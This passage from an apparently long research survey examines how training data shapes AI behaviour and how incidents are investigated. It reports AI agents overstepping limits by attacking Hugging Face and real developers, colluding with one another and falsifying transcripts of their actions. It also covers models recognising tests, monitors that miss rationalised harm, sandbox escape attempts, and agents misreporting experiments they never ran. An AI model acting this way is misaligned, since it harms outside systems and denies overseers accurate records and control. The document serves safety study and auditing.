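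The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of a weapons-related biology test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. When the researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the models improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. A few hundred steps of extra training can usually undo other safeguards, but these models resisted 10,000. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the work, says in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data but hopes it will be enough against people who have little such data. The researchers' data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

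These were small, fairly weak models, and the test used questions about related but harmless biology. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* says that Anthropic later reached similar conclusions with different methods, but that negative results from OpenAI are hard to reconcile with both. One reason for the conflict could be the breadth of the filter. If a developer removes only text about weapons, a capable model may work out much of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry. The same problem would probably be worse for hacking, which relies on general programming skill that a developer selling a coding model can't filter out.

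Filtering training data also has no effect on what people give the model later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations are scrambled on dangerous text, helped against this. But no defence they tried worked against further training combined with supplied text. This limit is more serious for models that can search the web, although someone who can find the text may not need the model to read it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a different approach, which confines risky knowledge to modules that a company can switch off.

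Tendencies seem harder to filter out of training data than knowledge. When earlier studies removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, but need no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Rosser and Lee's results, except the one for refusal, fit this explanation well.

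### Narrow data with broad effects

Training on reckless financial advice made Rosser and Lee's model misbehave on subjects unrelated to money. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this effect and named it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

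In the control experiments, training on secure code did not cause the broad change in behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The change therefore came from what the examples implied about the assistant. A filter that looked only at the code would have treated the two insecure-code datasets as the same.

A later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), suggests how this happens. It reports that a sparse autoencoder found a feature for a "toxic persona" in such models. Steering with this feature could strengthen or weaken the misalignment, and training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. This explanation resembles Rosser and Lee's, with a bad character in place of the assistant.

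Training may also favour the broad lesson for a simple reason. Suppose the data contains bad medical advice, and one question is about a pain in the jaw. A model that gives bad advice only on medical matters has to classify the question as medical or dental. If it assigns a 95% probability to the question being medical, it gives the bad answer a probability of at most about 0.95, for an error of at least 0.05. A model that gives bad advice about everything can give that answer a probability closer to 1, which reduces the error. The difference is small, but it adds up over thousands of training examples.

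In emergent misalignment a careful reader could at least see that something was wrong with the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues removed even that clue in *Subliminal Learning* (2025):

1. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it write thousands of lists of numbers.
2. They threw out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers.
3. They trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the lists.
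4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a misaligned model trained on insecure code, its students gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same model. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If the two start with identical weights and the teacher has moved a small step away, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject can't move it in the opposite direction from the teacher, and will usually move it closer. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later traced most of the transfer to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They also found that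 small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the transfer. The effect is most worrying for companies that train new models on text written by their older ones.

Deliberate attempts to get past a filter can also succeed. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that even harmless training in mathematics or coding, with no bad intent behind it, can lead models to reason their way around their own safety training.

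The effect of a dataset also depends on the model trained on it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical examples, and the models learned different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Someone who inspected only the shared examples could not have predicted the difference.

### Choosing data to improve behaviour

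Broad effects can also be useful. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models across the industry sometimes took extreme actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used training data to reduce this behaviour. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions across three such tests after different kinds of extra training.

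| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

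The result for ordinary good behaviour is surprising because all of those examples showed an AI refusing a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Adding the reasons made far more difference than adding the actions had. The advice conversations matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, although the AI in them never faces a temptation itself.

The advice data also did better on a broader automated audit, while training on scenarios like the tests mainly improved results on the tests themselves. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. This kind of training can leave a developer worse off, because it hides the evidence of a problem without fixing most of it.

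Training on documents also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These controlled comparisons are good evidence that the data caused the change in test results, but weaker evidence of a change in character. Both models that Kutasov and colleagues used in most experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they couldn't have learned about it in pretraining. They could still have recognised artificial scenarios, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. The researchers say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic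 action.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have picked the best-performing dataset in advance. The researchers tried many variants. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. Any catalogue of training data would describe both versions the same way, as conversations in which an AI gives ethical advice.

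### Predicting the effect before training

The examples that developers choose seem to be the right place to look for the sources of a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was surprised to find that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining combined with training on example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other models.

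*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes one way to predict how training examples will change a model's behaviour. The method finds a direction in the model's activations for a trait such as flattery by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. It then measures how much further the answers in a proposed training dataset lie along that direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts. The larger the difference, the more the trait tends to grow in training. The method also flagged some examples that a language model had judged harmless.

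This method can forecast behaviour before training because it uses only the untrained model and the data, but someone has to choose which trait to measure. A developer who checked Betley and colleagues' insecure code for flattery might have found nothing and gone ahead with training. Developers can instead train a small trial model and test it, but this catches only what the tests cover and may miss effects that appear in larger models.

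A reward signal is harder to inspect than a set of examples, because it is a score with no text to read. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) infer what a reward encourages from copies of a model saved during training. A language model analyses how the answers changed between copies and proposes an objective in plain words, such as "be concise". The method keeps the proposal that best explains the reward, then repeats the process for what is left. The final lists accounted for more than 90% of the reward's behaviour, and in one case included a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, which nobody had intended. The method can reveal such problems too late to prevent the training but early enough to stop a release. The unexplained part of the reward could still contain a rare and serious incentive.

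### Which claims data can support

Training data is the natural place to look for evidence that the data caused a behaviour, and the strong results all come from changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the results. A company that suspects that a particular dataset caused an incident can do the same. An influence score or a matching passage is a reason to run that experiment but can't replace it. Sometimes the company will find that the incident can't be traced to any small part of the data.

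Training data only suggests which behaviours to test for. Someone who knew that a student model had trained on lists of numbers would still have had to ask it about owls to discover its preference for them. The data also can't establish the mechanism behind a behaviour. Betley and colleagues' controls showed which examples caused the misalignment, but researchers needed white-box experiments on the models to find the persona feature.

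The claim that a model lacks whatever its training data lacks is most plausible for precise knowledge, since a model can't recall a fact that it never saw and can't infer. Even here the filter has to be very good. If 10,000 documents contain a dangerous fact and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 remain, and Sindlinger and colleagues treated ten mentions as enough to give their small models a fair chance of learning a fact. Clean data is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a tendency, because the lists of numbers that made a model misaligned contained nothing for a filter to find.

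## Investigations of deployed models

When a deployed model misbehaves, investigators have to work back from the outcome to the cause, often using incomplete records. Researchers who plant a behaviour or retrain a model on different data, by contrast, know what they changed.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company wrote in May that its automated tests had looked good and that a small group of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, released the update anyway.

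OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

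honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The model prefers the flattering answer once *w* exceeds one third. A developer could raise *w* to 0.3 without reversing the model's preference, but a slightly larger increase would reverse it.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no retraining experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The behaviour was not in doubt, because so many people had seen it. Flattery is also unusually easy for users to notice. If an update had made the model's advice slightly worse on one subject, users might never have complained.

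### What investigators could see of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. An agent here is a single run of a model that acts on its own using software tools. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

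In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a practice target through one particular flaw. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

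The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, and often millions of tokens long;
- a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Investigators therefore could not repeat an agent's decision with one detail changed, and their evidence about motive comes from what the agents did and wrote.

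For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Selecting them this way could make the attack look more widespread than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. To check whether any were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

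### Why the agents did it

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many could already produce the answer the test asked for, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it in the wrong way. They put enormous effort into getting past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

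An AI analyst tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought as they joined the attack. An agent could give several reasons, and the table shows most of the categories.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain passwords or shared infrastructure | 66 |
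| Explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, but when the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. The evidence favours METR's conclusion only moderately.

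There is better evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the test, though it examined only 10–30 transcripts for this question. A search of the full set of transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

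### What remained uncertain

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence by developing ways to make a transcript show a different action or result from the real one. At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained such a falsified entry. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test of the technique. The investigators couldn't rule out more serious tampering, though they thought it would have left some intermediate traces.

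OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents in training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and later ones, where they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

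OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about the wording. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US investigators have after a plane crash.

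The investigators could not have read all the transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed much of the data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyzing agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyzing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyzing agent suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the code.

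GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR had to consider whether its analysts were covering for the attackers. METR found no case of an analyst lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. This uncertainty matters most for the findings on motive and deception, which depend on interpretation. The investigators could check the number of agents involved more directly by tracing messages to the transcripts that produced them.

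### What white-box evidence added at Anthropic

When Anthropic investigated four incidents involving its own models, it could still run the models and read their activations. All four incidents occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the real internet accessible. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

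In July 2026, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the attacks to recklessness and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The table shows some of the evidence on Mythos 5.

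| Method | Finding |
|---|---|
| Read the chain of thought | It clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet at only 1% of actions |
| Show the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Add signs of reality before a key decision and rerun the model | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted about 45% of the time |
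| Read the activations | 19% of the actions that mentioned a simulation had a signal meaning "this is real" |

The first three rows are good evidence that the model's stated belief did not control its behaviour. The rerun is especially useful because it changed the belief and left the action rate about the same. But when Anthropic inserted a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route. Even then, in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

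The white-box evidence came from two tools. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a paragraph of text, which can include fabricated details. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. When Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a comparison set. The autoencoder produced the "this is real" signals in the table, at 44 of 234 actions. These results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. But a model reading a genuine web page might represent it as genuine-looking whatever it had concluded, so the signals may not reflect a hidden belief.

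Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to questions about its conduct. The autoencoder gave a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these descriptions might only reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

A second incident had a better control. An internal research model often said that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers where this happened, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model chose to stop. But the comparison may be weak, because the model didn't continue in only 15 answers to that question. At a rate of 10 in 210, we would expect less than one signal among 15 answers even if stopping made no difference.

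Anthropic calls the white-box results on Mythos 5 inconclusive by themselves. The results were consistent with the behavioural experiments and raised the possibility that the model's stated confidence was not genuine. Rerunning the model was more informative here than reading its activations.

Reruns also showed that one apparent success was partly luck. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. Anthropic replayed the moment many times, for up to ten actions each, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If every further ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

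### The warning that the pre-release audit missed

The system card for Mythos 5, the safety document released with it, had described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model. The card also reported that the model sometimes acted recklessly, and that interpretability evidence indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so. White-box methods had therefore found relevant evidence, but Anthropic later wrote that its audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

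Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but it identified a decision that probably made the problem worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and its results in alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it.

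It later resumed training from a copy saved halfway through, using a larger set of such exercises. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, the average fell from 5.2 at the halfway point to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it doesn't show that leaving them out created the tendency, which was already present at the halfway point.

### The UK testing incident

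The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had tested the models with some safety filters off and had deliberately given them access to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

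Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. To find out more, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

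The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved them, or they may have recognised the test.

### How recognising a test changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for alignment tests, which have to establish whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the chance. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that this is much harder than testing what a model *can* do. When Anthropic subtracted the direction for test recognition from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The scenarios stayed the same, so this is evidence that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the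 test. The 8% isn't necessarily the model's rate in real use, because the steering may have left some awareness in place or disturbed other things that keep the model well behaved. Subtracting a random direction of the same length helps check for such a disturbance.

Later models often recognised tests without saying so in their written reasoning. In about 29% of transcripts, interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test without mentioning it in its scratchpad, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. This unwritten suspicion rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Those are some of the situations where a misleading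 test result would do the most damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Believing that nothing was real seemed to make Mythos 5 behave worse. Anthropic built simulated versions of the summer's incidents and tested several models in them. The table shows how often some of these models took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and how often they tried to escape a restricted environment during ordinary software work.

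| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all these simulations, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out more often. In every run of the hacking exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its output described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The description was correct, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model may be harmless in real use if it attacks only what it correctly identifies as a simulation, but it is dangerous if it mistakes the real world for one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the setting as a simulation.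 The summer's incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 gave the same description while attacking real systems.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and the direction may differ between models. Anthropic or AISI could test whether newer models have really improved by repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on them and checking whether their rates of harmful action go up or down.

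Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in fully simulated hacking exercises with its safety filters off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, much as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet.

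### Whether a monitor would have noticed

*Monitorability* is how well an observer can catch unwanted behaviour from a model's outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic measured this on its first three incidents by running its existing monitors over the transcripts. One monitor, a language model, checks transcripts after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, probably too few to catch the incident, because the model's chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor caught the harm only because the model had written about it, and flagged nothing without the reasoning. The obvious response is to run the monitor both with and without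 the chain of thought, although this would raise more false alarms.

A second monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen in Anthropic's coding product, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those in an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7. It would have stopped 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal hacking exercise. The filters that normally block hacking would have stopped all three incidents near the start, but Anthropic had switched them off. These figures come from attacks that Anthropic already knew about, so they don't show how well a monitor would do on a new kind of failure.

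A monitor that reads the chain of thought can also catch only what the model writes there. In 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down, so such a monitor would have missed it. Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because it expected models to write down less of their reasoning.

The Hugging Face agents give some grounds for trusting written reasoning, at least for now. Many tried to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found that they didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought, where they openly discussed cheating. One wondered whether its thoughts were logged. METR suggests that the agents may have left their chains of thought unaltered because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them, so models have had little reason to learn to disguise them. If future models learn that investigators read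 their reasoning, it may become less candid. Mythos 5 shows a small sign of this, as it admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private and in 13% otherwise.

### From single cases to rates

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work. It found no further cases as serious as the four known ones, which together involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five.

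Neither figure measures how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to attack an outside system, while AISI's test combined a hacking task with open internet access and no safety filters. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its own simulations do.

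The searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access. The larger search first looked for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. It was designed to find models that reached the internet, so it would not have found one that quietly gave a user bad advice. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

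Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging, but the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that finds only about 47% of such incidents. The true figure could be even lower, because incidents already found are likely to be easier to find.

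## Using AI systems to explain and audit other AI systems

Claude read 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would have needed more than 750 working years to do the same. Some researchers hope that AI systems will take over much of the remaining work of auditing and explaining models. The gap might then close by itself, because every gain in capability would also produce better auditors, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

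### When automation saves work

This argument only works if checking an explanation takes less effort than producing one. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they interpreted by hand. Suppose an AI system proposes circuits instead, a fraction *q* of them are correct, and a person needs *c* hours to check each one. The cost of each correct circuit, in hours of the person's time, is then

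*c*/*q*

Suppose a researcher needs an eight-hour day to find a circuit without AI, and a third of the circuits an AI proposes are correct. If checking each proposal takes two hours, the researcher spends an average of six hours per correct circuit, a little less than without the AI. If each check takes three hours, the average is nine, and the researcher would work faster without the AI. Checks also let some mistakes through. If every correct circuit and 10% of the wrong ones pass, then 300 proposals yield 100 correct circuits and 20 wrong ones, so one in six of the accepted explanations is false.

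*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a case study of interpretability, also treats checking as the crucial question. It predicts that automated interpretability research will make progress that helps safety, but only on the grounds that computers can verify much of that progress. For subjects without automatic checks, such as the study of power-seeking, it argues that there is no good reason to expect automation on the same timetable.

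Some of an auditing agent's findings are easier to check than others. If the agent reports a prompt that makes a model blackmail someone, anyone can run the prompt again. Checking a proposed mechanism takes more work, but researchers can test its predictions by intervening on the model. If the agent reports that a model has no hidden aims, researchers can only repeat the audit or measure how often the agent misses such aims.

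Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when something is wrong. Its example is a family doctor who receives a prediction from a medical model. Even if the doctor liked it, a fluent justification that makes every prediction sound reasonable would fail this test.

### Agents that run audits

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes three auditing agents. The first investigates a model freely, and it uncovered a hidden goal. The second builds tests for behaviours described to it, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

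These results are encouraging but imprecise. Uncovering a goal once doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and in AuditBench a similar agent that could only chat with its targets succeeded in about a third of its audits. The parallel agent was tested on only ten behaviours, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 35% to 93%. Even at 88%, a developer who requests 100 tests still has to find the dozen or so that measure something else.

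The parallel agent, which Anthropic built while assessing Claude 4, also found behaviour that nobody had planted. One example is the "spiritual bliss" state, in which Claude models drift towards spiritual themes in long conversations. This is some evidence that such agents can find natural behaviours, though this one is obvious to anyone who reads the transcript.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates most of the work of building and running such conversations. It works as follows:

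1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. An invented example is "see whether the model hides an accounting error from its manager".
2. An "auditor" model creates the setting and any tools the target needs, then plays everyone the target deals with and adapts to what the target does.
3. A "judge" model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour and picks out the most interesting cases.
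4. The researcher reads those cases, revises the instructions and runs the audit again.

*Petri* describes a trial of an auditing tool on 14 leading models, with 111 seed instructions for each. The tool brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the models. Results of this kind are fairly easy to check because researchers can read the transcripts and judge whether the behaviour was bad.

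Petri explores only the situations that someone describes in a seed instruction. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 left out the kind of hacking exercise in which the model later did harm. An auditor model could have run such exercises many times if someone had asked for them. The auditor model also invents everything the target sees in a Petri conversation, so a capable target may recognise the test. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

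In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own audit procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company, but didn't train them to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models. With only five models, though, the result is compatible at 95% confidence with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The test also provides little evidence about models that hide their aims, or about recklessness of the kind Mythos 5 showed, which involves no plan to harm the company.

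### Labelling features at scale

Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Naming them at one minute each would take a person about 250 working years, so researchers use language models instead. One model describes what a feature responds to, and a second predicts from the description which new passages will activate it, as in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues.

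This test is easy when the other passages are random, but much harder when they are closely related. Suppose a feature is active only when a model refuses a request about weapons, but its label is "refusals". If the other passages are refusals on other subjects, choosing between them by the label will be no better than guessing.

Bad labels caused much of the autoencoders' trouble detecting concepts in *AxBench*. The labels Tigges and colleagues obtained from AI agents look better, since they could partly replace a neuron while the model ran. Cammarata hopes that agents will do much of the work of interpreting neurons, and this hope seems reasonable for the task of naming them.

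Explaining how named parts work together requires experiments, and agents make more serious mistakes with these. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove a component to see what changes) when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker's own system checks whether a project followed its plan, whether repeating its experiments gives the same results, and whether its findings extend to new cases. A computer can do much of this checking. But the speaker says that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers automate some of the evaluation too, and that they don't yet have tools for evaluating the automated evaluators.

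### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by giving extra training to a copy of the model they wanted to study. A question to the oracle might read "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by a few placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activations at those placeholders:

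**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v**/‖**v**‖

Here **h** is the oracle's own list of activations at a placeholder, **v** is the list from the target, and the bars mean length. If **h** is (3, 4), its length is 5. If **v** is (0, 2), the formula stretches it to (0, 5) so that its length matches, then adds it to **h**, giving (3, 9). This rescaling lets the oracle read activations of very different sizes.

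Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about a model's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights. They then tested the oracles on models with secrets, which the training had not included.

In one test, 20 models had each learned to help the user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, the models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three tests of this kind. It used a single question in place of procedures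 that other researchers had tuned by hand for each task.

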